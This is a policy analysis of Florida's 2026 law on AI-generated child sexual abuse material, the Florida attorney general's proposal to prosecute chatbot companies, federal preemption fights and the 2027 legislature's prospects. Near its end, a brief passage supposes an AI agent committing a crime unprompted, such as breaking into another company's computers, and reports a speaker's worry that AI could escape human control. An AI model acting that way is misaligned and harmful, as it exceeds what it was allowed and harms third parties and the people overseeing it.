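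The House Judiciary Committee removed the bill's mandatory minimum sentences for creating and sending AI-generated material, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which does not explain why. The Florida Senate's companion bill, *SB 1750* (2026), had a mandatory minimum for creating such material when Martin first filed it. Adults who send images of real children still face at least five years in most cases.

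### What it punishes

Florida first made it a crime in 2024 to create or possess computer-generated child sexual abuse material. HB 1159 kept the 2024 definition, which covers an image of a fictitious person engaged in sexual conduct whom a reasonable person would take for a real child. The definition does not mention AI, so it also covers images made with ordinary editing software. An image of an identifiable child falls under the older law on real children, even if a computer produced it.

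The table gives the maximum prison term and the usual maximum fine for each offense.

| What the person did | Before 1 July 2026 | Since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally created generated material | 5 years, $5,000 | 15 years, $10,000 |
| Sent generated material to someone else | No specific offense | 15 years, $10,000 |
| Knowingly possessed generated material | 5 years, $5,000 | 5 years, $5,000 |
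| Knowingly possessed material showing a real child | 5 years, $5,000 | 15 years, $10,000 |

Sgt. Christopher King, a Gainesville police detective, said HB 1159 makes it easier to bring charges because police don't have to determine whether an image is based on a real child, according to The Independent Florida Alligator's *A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material* (2026). But the 2024 law had already made most of that change. HB 1159 also gives prosecutors a new reason to determine whether the child is real, because someone caught with an image now faces up to 15 years in prison if so and up to five if not.

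The law may be open to a First Amendment challenge. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that appeared to show children but involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower ban on images "indistinguishable from" those of real minors. Florida's definition resembles the one in the 2003 ban.

The Florida Senate staff analysis of SB 1750 describes this history. The later rulings it cites in favor of such bans concern images that put a real child's face on someone else's body, and they don't settle whether a state can punish images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors could argue that most such images are obscene and therefore not protected by the First Amendment, but the Florida offense doesn't require them to prove obscenity.

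The analysis nevertheless concludes that Florida's definitions are consistent with Supreme Court rulings. But it is referring to the definitions in chapter 847 of the statutes, and the definition of generated material is in chapter 827. Senators still voted for the bill unanimously, so constitutional doubts alone probably won't stop them from passing a popular crime bill.

### Whether it reaches the company

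The law punishes any "person" who intentionally creates the material, and Florida's statutes generally define "person" to include corporations. A company that built an image generator to produce this material could therefore be guilty. But the maker of a general-purpose tool does not intend to create such images, especially if it trains the tool to refuse, so the obvious defendant is the user who typed the request.

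The new offense of sending the material is less clear. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026) applies it to anyone who "knew or reasonably should have known" what he was transmitting. To transmit means to send something and cause it to be delivered, over the internet or otherwise. A company whose online image generator returns a picture to a user in Florida has arguably done that. If the company's own tests had shown that the tool sometimes produced such material, a prosecutor could argue that it should have known.

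That theory would be hard to win with. A court would have to accept that a company "should have known" about a particular picture because it knew its filters sometimes failed. The prosecutor would probably also have to tie the conduct to a manager.

Legislators do not seem to have meant the bill to expose AI companies to prosecution, since the Senate analysis lists its effect on the private sector as "None." Still, they voted for a 15-year felony that requires only that the sender should have known what he was sending. A sponsor who wanted a negligence standard in a chatbot law could cite that vote, though a company cannot read every conversation the way a person can usually look at a picture before sending it.

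The law could also create legal risk for companies that test their safeguards. Its section on generated material exempts only people who possess or view the material as part of a law enforcement investigation. An engineer who deliberately prompts an image generator for illegal pictures, to check that it blocks them, risks committing a felony if it produces them. A bill on company liability should probably include an exemption for safety testing, since the state could otherwise punish companies for testing as well as for failing to test.

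### Enforcement since July

The Independent Florida Alligator reported one case in the law's first weeks. On 8 July sheriff's deputies in Alachua County arrested a clinical assistant professor at the University of Florida for possessing child sexual abuse material. They later found AI-generated files, which led to additional charges.

The case reveals little about the new law. If the additional charges were for possession, they were brought under the 2024 offense, whose penalty HB 1159 did not change. No outlet had reported a charge against an AI company under HB 1159 by 6 December 2026.

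Legislators did not expect a large number of cases. State forecasters estimated that a similar version of the bill would send at least 25 more people to prison across all of its offenses, most of which do not involve AI. Jennifer Dritt, who directs the Florida Council Against Sexual Violence, told the Alligator that the law was "certainly not meaningless" but that its effect remained to be seen.

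Tech companies already help police find offenders. The task force that the Gainesville police host works from tips that platforms such as Facebook and TikTok send to a national clearinghouse, which received 21.3 million reports last year. An AI company that discovers illegal images mainly supplies evidence under HB 1159, but the September proposal could also make it a defendant, and its report about a user might be used against it. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about but not to search for it, so a company that feared prosecution might search less.

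### Why the House passed this bill

The published accounts quote no House member explaining why HB 1159 deserved a vote and the AI Bill of Rights did not. Two reasons given for supporting HB 1159 have little to do with AI. Members of the Judiciary Committee praised the bill for closing loopholes, according to Citizen Portal, and DeSantis spoke about "holding dangerous criminals and sex offenders accountable for their crimes," according to Space Coast Daily's *Gov. Ron DeSantis Signs Legislation Strengthening Protections for Children* (2026).

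The most likely explanation is that House leaders saw HB 1159 as a sex-crimes bill. They sent it first to the Criminal Justice Subcommittee, while the House version of the AI Bill of Rights went first to a subcommittee on information technology. The day after the House passed HB 1159, Perez argued for leaving AI to the federal government and apparently saw no contradiction.

Politics probably also helped the bill pass. A vote against it would have been very hard to explain in an election year, and AI companies had little reason to lobby against it. Because the bill came from a House member, Perez could also pass it without giving DeSantis a victory in their feud.

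The House has imposed duties on companies as well as punishing users. In 2025, also under Perez, the Legislature passed Brooke's Law, which requires websites and apps to take down an altered sexual image if the person in it asks, ClickOrlando (2025) reported. Brooke Curry, the daughter of a former Jacksonville mayor, had struggled to get an AI-generated nude of herself removed. A company that makes no good-faith effort to remove such images violates the state's consumer-protection act and can face civil penalties, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

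The passage of Brooke's Law is more consistent with Perez's stated objection to a patchwork of state rules than with a wish to shield tech companies. President Trump had signed a similar federal requirement in May 2025, a few weeks before DeSantis signed Florida's, so the state law added little to what large platforms would soon have had to do anyway. No federal law makes chatbot companies criminally liable for their users' crimes in the way Uthmeier proposes.

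### From the user to the company

HB 1159 and the September proposal both use criminal law against harms involving AI, and Uthmeier named AI-generated abuse material as one of those harms. Both also reach beyond Florida. HB 1159 lets the state prosecute someone outside Florida who sends generated material to a person in the state.

HB 1159 and the September proposal differ mainly in who can be prosecuted. Suppose a man in Orlando asks an online image generator for a sexual picture of a child who does not exist, and it produces one. Under HB 1159, he faces up to 15 years in prison, and the company probably faces no penalty. Under the September proposal, prosecutors could also charge the company because its system contributed to the crime.

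A good argument for going after the company is that it can stop thousands of users at once by improving its filters, while police have to find users one at a time, usually after the images exist. Going after the company would not work if the man ran an open-weight model on his own computer, but HB 1159 would still apply to him.

The September proposal would also be harder to apply. Under HB 1159, the main evidence is the picture, and a jury can decide whether it meets the definition by looking at it. No message in the Florida State University case is illegal by itself, so to convict OpenAI, a jury would have to read a long conversation and decide when ordinary answers became participation in a murder.

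Legislators who like Uthmeier's idea but worry about its breadth could start by amending the 2024 offense to punish a company that knows its generator produces child sexual abuse material and recklessly keeps offering the generator to the public. The crime would be well defined, and because the company's system would have made the illegal material itself, there would be less dispute about whether it "participated." Few legislators would want to vote against such a law. But it would do nothing about chatbots that help people plan shootings, the problem Uthmeier has talked about most.

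## Who supports and who opposes criminal penalties

Few people outside Uthmeier's press conference had taken a public position on the September proposal by 6 December 2026. No statement about it has turned up from Governor DeSantis, OpenAI or NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies. Many more groups took sides on the AI Bill of Rights, but that bill relied on civil penalties, so its supporters might still oppose prosecuting companies.

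### Reactions to the September proposal

| Person or group | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|
| Mark Glass, head of the state police agency | Appeared with Uthmeier; spoke about criminals who use AI, not about charging companies |
| Melissa Sims, nurse consultant | Called for accountability "from investigation to courtroom" |
| Legislators | Several interested, according to Uthmeier; none named |
| Governor DeSantis | No statement found |
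| OpenAI | No statement found |
| NetChoice | No statement found |
| Other AI companies and trade groups, such as TechNet, Chamber of Progress, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | None quoted in coverage of the announcement |
| Florida business lobbies, elected prosecutors, sheriffs, civil-liberties groups, victims' families | None quoted in coverage of the announcement |

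The last two rows are based on five news reports of the announcement, by The Capitolist, CBS News, FOX 35 Orlando, Fox 13 News and WLRN. Any of these groups could have posted a statement or written to a legislator without appearing in those reports.

Among people outside government, Sims came closest to endorsing criminal penalties. "We are dealing with technology that is far greater than our laws," she said in Tampa, according to Fox 13 News. But she was complaining about how investigators handle digital evidence, not about companies such as OpenAI.

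The trade groups have probably stayed silent because of timing more than indifference. CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, sent senators its letter against SB 482 about three weeks after the sponsor filed the bill and a week before the first hearing. Uthmeier has published no bill, so lobbyists have no text to criticize, and a public reply would mostly give him more news coverage. OpenAI also has reason to stay quiet because it is under criminal investigation, and anything its executives say about what they knew could become evidence.

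DeSantis's position is less clear. He used the Florida State University shooting to argue for the AI Bill of Rights, which suggests sympathy for Uthmeier's aims, but he was asking for civil rules. He also could have called a special session on the proposal but did not.

Two outside assessments have some bearing on the proposal, but neither supports or opposes it. FOX 35 Orlando called criminal liability for AI developers "a significant expansion of legal responsibility" and expected close legal scrutiny if Florida adopted it. Six days before the announcement, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026). Calvert thought other plaintiffs would learn from Florida's civil suit against OpenAI how to sue chatbot companies, and lawmakers would learn which alleged problems they might want to ban. His prediction about lawmakers fits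 Uthmeier's proposal, but he was not discussing criminal law.

Before anyone had publicly objected that the proposal would ban AI, Uthmeier said, "This is not a ban on AI," and added that he wanted AI to help people "catch bad guys." A more serious concern is that companies would withdraw from Florida on their own. Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026) reported that state efforts to rein in social media and pornography sites had led some companies to block access across an entire state. OpenAI would be reluctant to lose its millions of users in Florida, but a small company with 2,000 users there might decide that they aren't worth the risk of a felony charge.

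### Positions on the earlier Florida bills

The first Senate hearing on SB 482, in January 2026, provides the best record of who might support or oppose criminal penalties for companies, but none of the people quoted there was discussing such penalties.

CCIA made the main case against the bill. Its state policy manager, Tom Mann, said it "increases compliance burdens without delivering clear safety benefits," according to CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" amid tech group's opposition*. He also argued that differing state laws make it harder for companies to offer new features in some states and could undermine free expression online.

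Tom Leek, the sponsor, replied, "If we don't act, and Congress doesn't act, those protections won't exist." This is a good reply to anyone who wants Florida to leave the subject to the federal government, as then-Speaker Perez did. It is a less convincing answer to Mann, because a protection that does not work is not worth having even if nobody else offers one.

Ryan Kennedy of the Florida Citizens Alliance, a conservative group, told the committee that a third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions" and that some relationships with chatbots had ended in deaths. Those deaths are a strong reason to look for a remedy, but they are not evidence that SB 482 would have prevented them.

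Mann's complaint about compliance would be stronger against a criminal law with a vague standard. SB 482 at least specified what companies had to do, such as getting a parent's consent and reminding users every hour that they were talking to a machine. Under Uthmeier's outline, a company would have to guess which safeguards would satisfy a prosecutor. Mann's complaint about safety benefits is harder to assess. Criminal penalties would improve safety if fear of conviction made companies fix failures they would otherwise leave alone, but neither side has offered evidence about that. OpenAI already faces civil suits over the same shooting, so any extra deterrence would have to come from the stigma of a conviction or the threat of suspension.

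The bill's supporters included the Florida AFL-CIO, the state's federation of labor unions, and the Christian Family Coalition. This unusual alliance suggests that chatbot regulation does not divide Florida neatly by party. It is weaker evidence of their views on prosecution, because a union might like consumer protections and still distrust a law that gives the attorney general power to shut down an employer.

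Sen. Carlos Guillermo Smith, an Orlando Democrat, made the remark closest to Uthmeier's thinking. He said AI systems were already "engaging in sexually explicit abusive behavior towards children," and he wanted the law to make clear that this is forbidden. Like Uthmeier, he blamed the system and not only its users. He also asked for clearer definitions, which Uthmeier has not supplied. A narrow criminal bill about chatbots that sexually abuse children might therefore attract some Democrats, though Smith did not propose one.

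Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies and Google over her son's death, is the best-known Floridian to campaign on the subject. In December 2025 she joined DeSantis at a roundtable in South Florida and said that an AI chatbot had "groomed" her son, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI Bill of Rights will move forward* (2025). Mandi Furniss, a mother from Texas whose family had also been affected, spoke too. Garcia's lawsuit shows that she wants companies to answer for what their chatbots do, but she could want damages and safety rules without wanting a criminal trial. The September proposal might not cover a case like hers, since encouraging a suicide may not be a crime in Florida.

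CCIA and NetChoice, which oppose SB 482, have sued before after losing in the Legislature. They are challenging Florida's 2024 law on children's social media accounts and a 2021 law that stops platforms from banning political candidates. A criminal statute would give them a reason to sue before anyone is charged, which companies can do if they face a credible threat of prosecution. Uthmeier's investigation of OpenAI would make that threat easy to show.

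### Trump's executive order

The other major opponent of state AI laws has been the White House. In 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99-1. The idea returned in late November. On 4 December DeSantis called a ten-year moratorium an "overreach" that might be unconstitutional, WLRN (2025) reported. A week later, on 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same laws. It gave instructions to several parts of the federal government:

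- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful output.
- States with laws on that list could lose some federal money for high-speed internet.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones.
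- White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws.

The order names three main subjects that the draft law should leave to the states: child safety, data centers, and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions limit only what the advisers could recommend to Congress, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child-safety law, though the exceptions make such a suit less likely.

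DeSantis relied on the first exception when he said that his AI Bill of Rights was "going to be very consistent" with the order. Leek told CBS News that his protections were "in line with what Trump wants." Uthmeier could make the same claim about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but not about the Florida State shooting, in which a 20-year-old is accused of killing two adults. If Florida punished OpenAI for factual answers to the accused gunman, federal lawyers could also cite the wording about truthful output and argue that the state was forcing a chatbot to withhold true information.

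An executive order cannot void a state statute. If Florida enacted Uthmeier's proposal in May 2027, the law would stay in force until a court blocked it, and a judge would need to find that it conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute. The president's disapproval would not be grounds for blocking it. The order adds the Justice Department, with its resources, as another possible plaintiff, but it adds nothing to the legal arguments that OpenAI or NetChoice could already make.

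The threat to internet funding is more direct. The federal program allotted Florida about $1.17 billion, but the order targets only what is left after a state has paid to build its networks.

DeSantis said in December 2025 that Florida would win if the federal government sued, because the state was acting within its rights under the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. He was right that the order alone could not stop him. His argument would be weaker against an act of Congress, because Congress can override state rules for companies that do business across state lines. He has a better case against a bare moratorium, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws.

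Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the Justice Department's task force in January 2026. It has had no Florida chatbot law to challenge because the House did not pass one. The order's effect in Florida has instead been political, as when Perez cited it against that bill. A sponsor of criminal penalties can expect the White House to contact House leaders again in the spring, well before any lawsuit.

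The administration has also asked Congress to act on a framework for AI legislation that would create a national approach and override state laws it considers too burdensome, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. That article appeared after Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June, so the dispute between DeSantis and the White House outlasted the April special session.

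### How federal bills would treat a Florida law

Congress could do what the order cannot, but recent proposals have moved away from overriding the states.

| Proposal | Published | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | June 2026 | Would override some state laws on AI developers for three years |
| Draft bill circulated by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude | October 2026 | Would override some state laws |
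| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | By early December 2026 | Would leave stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act, by Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | December 2026 | Would leave stronger state laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | December 2026 | Would leave stronger state laws in force |

The June draft was the most serious threat to state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal plan yet for the safety of the most advanced models, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override too many state laws.

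Even that draft might have left much of what Uthmeier wants intact. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the draft would not override state laws of "general applicability," meaning laws that apply to everyone, not only AI companies. Florida's existing accomplice statute is such a law, so the investigation of OpenAI could have continued. The draft also would not have covered what happens after a company releases a model, and DLA Piper expected state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbot conversations to survive.

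A new state criminal law would have been safest from being overridden by Congress's June draft if it punished what a chatbot told a user. A law that punished a company for how it trained the model would have been at greater risk, because the draft, in DLA Piper's view, could override several state laws that impose duties on developers. Uthmeier's phrase "practical control" covers design and training as well as deployment. If Congress returns to something like the June draft, it would be safer for his drafters to base the crime on what the chatbot tells a user.

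Trahan and Obernolte later introduced a first version of the FRONTIER Act. In a statement that Capitol Releases carried, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside audits of AI, welcomed the bill but asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready. This is a sensible way to settle part of the dispute, because it would eventually give companies the single set of rules that CCIA wants and would avoid the gap in protection that worried Leek. But none of these bills is mainly about chatbots that help users commit ordinary crimes, so Florida could wait a long time for a replacement.

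Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Advocacy groups took the states' side that same week. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, sent a letter to Senate leaders. They wanted binding federal safety standards that states could exceed, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The letter did not mention Uthmeier's announcement, made eight days earlier. The groups' approach would leave Florida free to pass a criminal law, whether or not they support one.

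Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described Anthropic's draft AI safety bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company has not publicly connected the draft to Florida, so the draft is not evidence of how Anthropic views criminal penalties.

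By December the three leading bills on advanced AI all left stronger state laws alone. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which somewhat resembles Uthmeier's proposal. His proposal goes further because it would make the company a criminal defendant and cover crimes that users commit.

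The shift helps Uthmeier, but less than it might appear from the table. Democrats wrote most of the December proposals, while the White House has asked for the opposite. All the proposals will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two months before Florida's session opens. Members can reintroduce them, with or without the same treatment of state law, so Florida legislators will probably vote without knowing what Congress will do, and opponents can again tell them to wait.

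### Election spending

AI was a campaign issue in Florida in 2026. Atterbury and Leonard (2026), in *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America*, reported in June that Florida Republicans, led by DeSantis and Uthmeier, were pushing to regulate AI harder than Republicans in any other Republican-led state. They were using bills, lawsuits and campaign messages.

AI investors have put money behind the opposite view through Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors one national policy over separate state laws. The group, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

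That figure is national, and news coverage of Uthmeier's proposal does not say how much AI interests spent on Florida's 2026 races. Federal super PACs report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, and state political committees report to Florida's Division of Elections, so much of the money is traceable. Nonprofit groups that do not have to name their donors could have spent additional money.

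Contributions to the committees that House and Senate leaders control would matter more for this proposal than the statewide total, because either presiding officer can stop a bill alone.

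## The Legislature and governor who will decide in 2027

As of 6 December 2026, news coverage and web searches showed no Florida bill to make AI companies criminally liable for their chatbots' part in crimes, and no sponsor for one. Only the House and Senate bill lists could confirm whether one had been filed.

Most of the people who would decide on such a bill are new. Since the AI Bill of Rights failed in April, Sam Garrison has become speaker of the House and Jim Boyd president of the Senate. Byron Donalds becomes governor on 5 January. All three are Republicans. No statement from any of them about the September proposal has been found.

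### No bill in December

No one has filed the proposal as a bill, so it has neither stalled nor failed in the Legislature.

No other AI bill for the 2027 session had surfaced by 6 December either. The latest AI bill found was SB 2-D, the April version of the AI Bill of Rights, on the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* page.

On 6 December the 2027 session was still 86 days away, and Florida legislators tend to file AI bills late. The table shows when they filed six bills for the 2026 regular session, which opened on 13 January, and the equivalent dates for the 2027 session.

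| 2026 bill | Days before the session opened | Equivalent date for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| HB 659, on companion chatbots | 40 | 21 January |
| SB 482, the AI Bill of Rights | 22 | 8 February |
| SB 1344, on companion chatbots | 6 | 24 February |
| HB 1159, on child sexual abuse material | 6 | 24 February |
| HB 1395, the House version of SB 482 | 4 | 26 February |
| SB 1750, the Senate version of HB 1159 | 4 | 26 February |

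If legislators followed the same pattern, the first AI bill would appear in late January. That pattern is based on only six bills. House leaders have proposed earlier filing deadlines, which could bring the House dates forward, but new members took their seats only in November, so filings may come later this time.

A sponsor could also be drafting a bill already. Florida's public-records law lets the Legislature keep a member's drafting requests and unshared drafts private, so a bill can be nearly finished before the public knows about it. Its title may not mention chatbots, so anyone checking the lists can also look for "practical control" and "monitorship," two of the more distinctive terms in WUWF's summary of the proposal.

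### Speaker Garrison

Garrison, who represents Fleming Island in Clay County, took over the House on 17 November and called for urgency on AI in his first speech as speaker. He said many people in the tech industry expect that, within a year or two, AI systems will improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer understand or control them. "This is not science fiction," he told members, according to Focal News.

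The speech broke with his predecessor, Daniel Perez. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan noted that the House had spent two years leaving AI rules to the federal government.

It was also a change for Garrison. In an interview on 29 December 2025, he said DeSantis had "some very, very good points" about AI, but asked about the governor's belief that AI was heading in a bad direction for Floridians, he replied, "I'm not sure that I agree or disagree with him on that." Jacksonville Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026) found it unclear how far apart the two men were. In the spring Garrison publicly agreed with Perez that the federal government should lead, though he seems to have added that the state would have to act if Congress did not. By November he was no longer telling the House to wait.

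Garrison's speech is good evidence that AI bills will get hearings, but much weaker evidence that criminal penalties will. Uthmeier is mostly worried about people who use chatbots to commit crimes, while Garrison was worried about humans losing control of AI. Convicting OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting would do little to stop an AI system from improving itself.

The two concerns overlap when an AI agent commits a crime nobody told it to commit, such as breaking into another company's computers. A sponsor who wanted Garrison's support could write the bill around such cases. That bill would differ from the one Uthmeier described in Tampa, where his main examples were killings by people.

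Garrison's comments on the data centers that AI companies depend on suggest that he prefers to let companies operate under strict conditions. He told the interviewer that he does not like telling people what to do with their land, so Amazon could build a data center if it wanted one, but the company would have to be "regulated like heck" to protect residents' water and electricity. Uthmeier's outline sets no conditions in advance and punishes the company after something goes wrong. A bill that specified which safeguards a company needed, and allowed prosecution only of companies that ignored them, would be closer to what Garrison has said he wants.

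He also expected AI to cut across party lines. Very conservative Republicans and very liberal Democrats might find common cause, he said, "maybe not what to do with AI" but how to do it. So legislators who agree that chatbots are dangerous could still disagree about Uthmeier's proposal to prosecute the companies that make them.

Perez's feud with DeSantis probably hurt the AI Bill of Rights, but it is no longer an obstacle. Jacksonville Today described Garrison as an ally of DeSantis who sometimes disagrees with him on policy. That alliance may help Uthmeier, DeSantis's former chief of staff, but probably not much once DeSantis has left office.

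### The new technology committee

Garrison has created an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee. It will study AI and other new technologies and oversee the state's own technology services, Focal News reported. He had planned the change before his speech. *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption* (Sexton, 2026) reported that Garrison sent members a memo on 5 November announcing two new standing committees and the return of a third, on public corruption. The memo did not name their leaders or members.

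According to Sexton, Garrison announced his committee chairs on 9 November, so the technology committee presumably has a chair, but that person's identity is unconfirmed. This is probably the most useful missing fact about the House, because the chair may decide whether a chatbot bill gets a hearing.

Uthmeier's bill might not go to the committee. The speaker could treat it as a crime bill, as his predecessor's team did with HB 1159, and send it first to members who mostly handle sentencing and policing, or he could treat it as a technology bill, as they did with the AI Bill of Rights. Sending it to both kinds of committee would give it a more thorough review but less time. Criminal law specialists would be better placed to notice that the proposal does not specify a state of mind, while technology specialists would be more likely to ask what a developer can control after it releases a model.

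In 2026 both the House version of the AI Bill of Rights and SB 2-D died in a subcommittee on information technology. The new full committee on advanced technology gives AI bills a more prominent place to start. But the old subcommittee did not kill those bills on its own, since Perez had openly opposed them. The new committee will matter mainly if Garrison wants its bills to pass.

The revived Public Integrity Committee, whose job is to investigate public corruption, could complicate Uthmeier's relations with the House. A grand jury put him at the center of the Hope Florida scandal. There are no reports that the committee plans to investigate the scandal, but if it did, Uthmeier would be asking House members for a major new criminal law while their colleagues were investigating him.

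### Senate President Boyd

Boyd, from Bradenton, named the cost of living as a top priority, with few details, and said, "It is imperative that we tackle affordability." His first speech left his position on AI unclear, but *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) reported that the two leaders' priorities for the next two years also included education, environmental preservation and AI. Garrison, not Boyd, called for urgency on AI.

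Boyd was already a senator when the Senate twice passed the AI Bill of Rights, and he did not vote against it either time. Only about half of the Senate's 40 seats were on the ballot in November, so many of the senators who supported the bill are still there.

Those votes suggest that senators are comfortable regulating chatbot companies and will not insist on waiting for Congress, though they do not show that the Senate would pass criminal penalties. If Garrison means what he said, the harder question in 2027 may be what a bill should contain. The two chambers never had to negotiate that for the AI Bill of Rights.

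### Fifty Democrats

Democrats gained several seats in November by campaigning on the cost of living, and their House caucus now has 50 members, the most in decades. Republicans hold about 70 of the 120 House seats. They can still pass any bill without Democratic votes, but they can no longer reach the higher thresholds alone. The table assumes that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| What the House wants to do | Votes needed | Extra votes Republicans would need |
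|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 61 | None |
| Extend the session past 30 April | 72 | 2 |
| Read a bill more than once on the same day | 80 | 10 |
| Add a subject to a special session | 80 | 10 |
| Override a veto | 80 | 10 |

A chatbot bill might need one of these larger majorities if it fell behind schedule, but not otherwise. For example, if the House took up a Senate bill in the last days of April, Democrats could stop members from speeding up its readings. That gives a sponsor reason to seek Democratic support early, even though Republicans have the votes to pass the bill themselves.

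The new Democratic leader, Christine Hunschofsky of Parkland, sponsored HB 659, the narrow companion chatbot bill that died in a House subcommittee in March. She said her members were "ready to listen, find common ground," but would "speak up" if Republicans shut them out of decisions affecting their districts. Her bill relied on civil enforcement, so she may well want to regulate chatbot companies without prosecuting them. Still, the sponsor of Uthmeier's proposal would be dealing with a Democratic leader who knows the subject.

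Democrats are already unhappy with House rule changes proposed on 17 November, which would set earlier filing deadlines and let members rewrite a bill and pass it on the same day. Rep. Gallop Franklin, a Tallahassee Democrat, objected that "our constituents' needs do not follow our legislative calendar."

An earlier deadline would leave Uthmeier less time to find a House sponsor. But if bills were easier to rewrite, a sponsor who missed the deadline could add criminal penalties to a related bill that someone else had already filed. The state constitution limits each law to one subject, so the other bill would have to be about something like AI or crime. This would also be a poor way to write the law, because members would have only hours to choose between requiring recklessness and requiring knowledge, and that choice could decide whether a court upholds it.

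### Amendment 3

Whatever they think of AI, legislators will spend much of the spring on Amendment 3, the property tax cut that more than 60 percent of voters approved. It raises the homestead exemption, the untaxed part of an owner-occupied home's value, from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028. Local governments would lose an estimated $12 billion. Garrison called this "the biggest fiscal challenge Florida has faced in a generation."

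Opponents of the amendment, including police, firefighters and some Republican leaders, argued that rural counties could not absorb the cut without harming essential services. Legislators will therefore face pressure to help those counties or let them raise money in other ways, and they also have to write the state budget.

The chatbot proposal would have had a poor chance in a special session on the tax cut. Unless the call for the session had named AI, House Republicans alone would have been about ten votes short of adding the proposal. Now that DeSantis has stopped insisting on a special session, legislators will probably deal with Amendment 3 in the regular session, where it could take time away from other bills.

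A big tax fight does not usually stop smaller bills, however. Property taxes were also expected to dominate the 2026 session, and both chambers still passed HB 1159 unanimously. The AI Bill of Rights died that spring because the speaker opposed it, and there is no sign that the House ran out of time. Amendment 3 is a bigger danger to a bill that needs long negotiations. Uthmeier's probably would, unless he settles what state of mind it requires and which crimes it covers before a member files it.

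Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The attorney general's department asked for less than $1 million to enforce the AI Bill of Rights. Even if criminal cases against large companies cost ten times as much, that would be less than 0.1% of the $12 billion that local governments stand to lose.

### Governor-elect Donalds

Donalds, a Republican congressman whom President Trump endorsed, beat the Democrat David Jolly in November. On 1 June 2026, the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI, Donalds said that he and Trump had a "slight disagreement" over who should regulate AI and that "the states do need to lead," according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

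He argued that Congress, where he had served since 2021, was too slow for states to rely on it alone when AI was already affecting people's safety and privacy. "It's so difficult getting good policy through that place," he said.

This is nearly the opposite of Perez's argument, and it makes Donalds unlikely to veto a bill on the ground that AI regulation belongs to Washington. Reversing himself would also be awkward if the White House asked him to stop a Florida bill. But he was talking about a "regulatory framework," which usually means rules that companies must follow, and he could support those while thinking that criminal charges go too far.

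In May 2025, however, he voted in Congress for the House version of the budget bill, which would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban was a small part of a large tax and spending bill that almost every House Republican supported, so the vote is weak evidence of what he thought of the ban. His June 2026 statement is more recent and more specific.

Most of his other public positions on AI are about data centers:

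- On 20 July he announced a bill in Congress that would require data centers to get their electricity and water privately instead of from public systems, as Brown (2026), in *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation*, reported. The bill matched an earlier initiative of Trump's.
- Later that week he opposed a statewide moratorium on data centers but backed state and city rules to protect water supplies and hold down electricity bills, according to Newborn (2026), in *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers*.
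- After the election he repeated a campaign promise: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center."

These positions show that Donalds is willing to put conditions on the AI industry when voters complain about it, but not to stop it statewide. That might make him wary of the most drastic penalty Uthmeier mentioned, suspending a company's business in Florida. A moratorium is only loosely comparable to a suspension, though, because it would apply to companies that had done nothing wrong, while a suspension would follow a criminal conviction.

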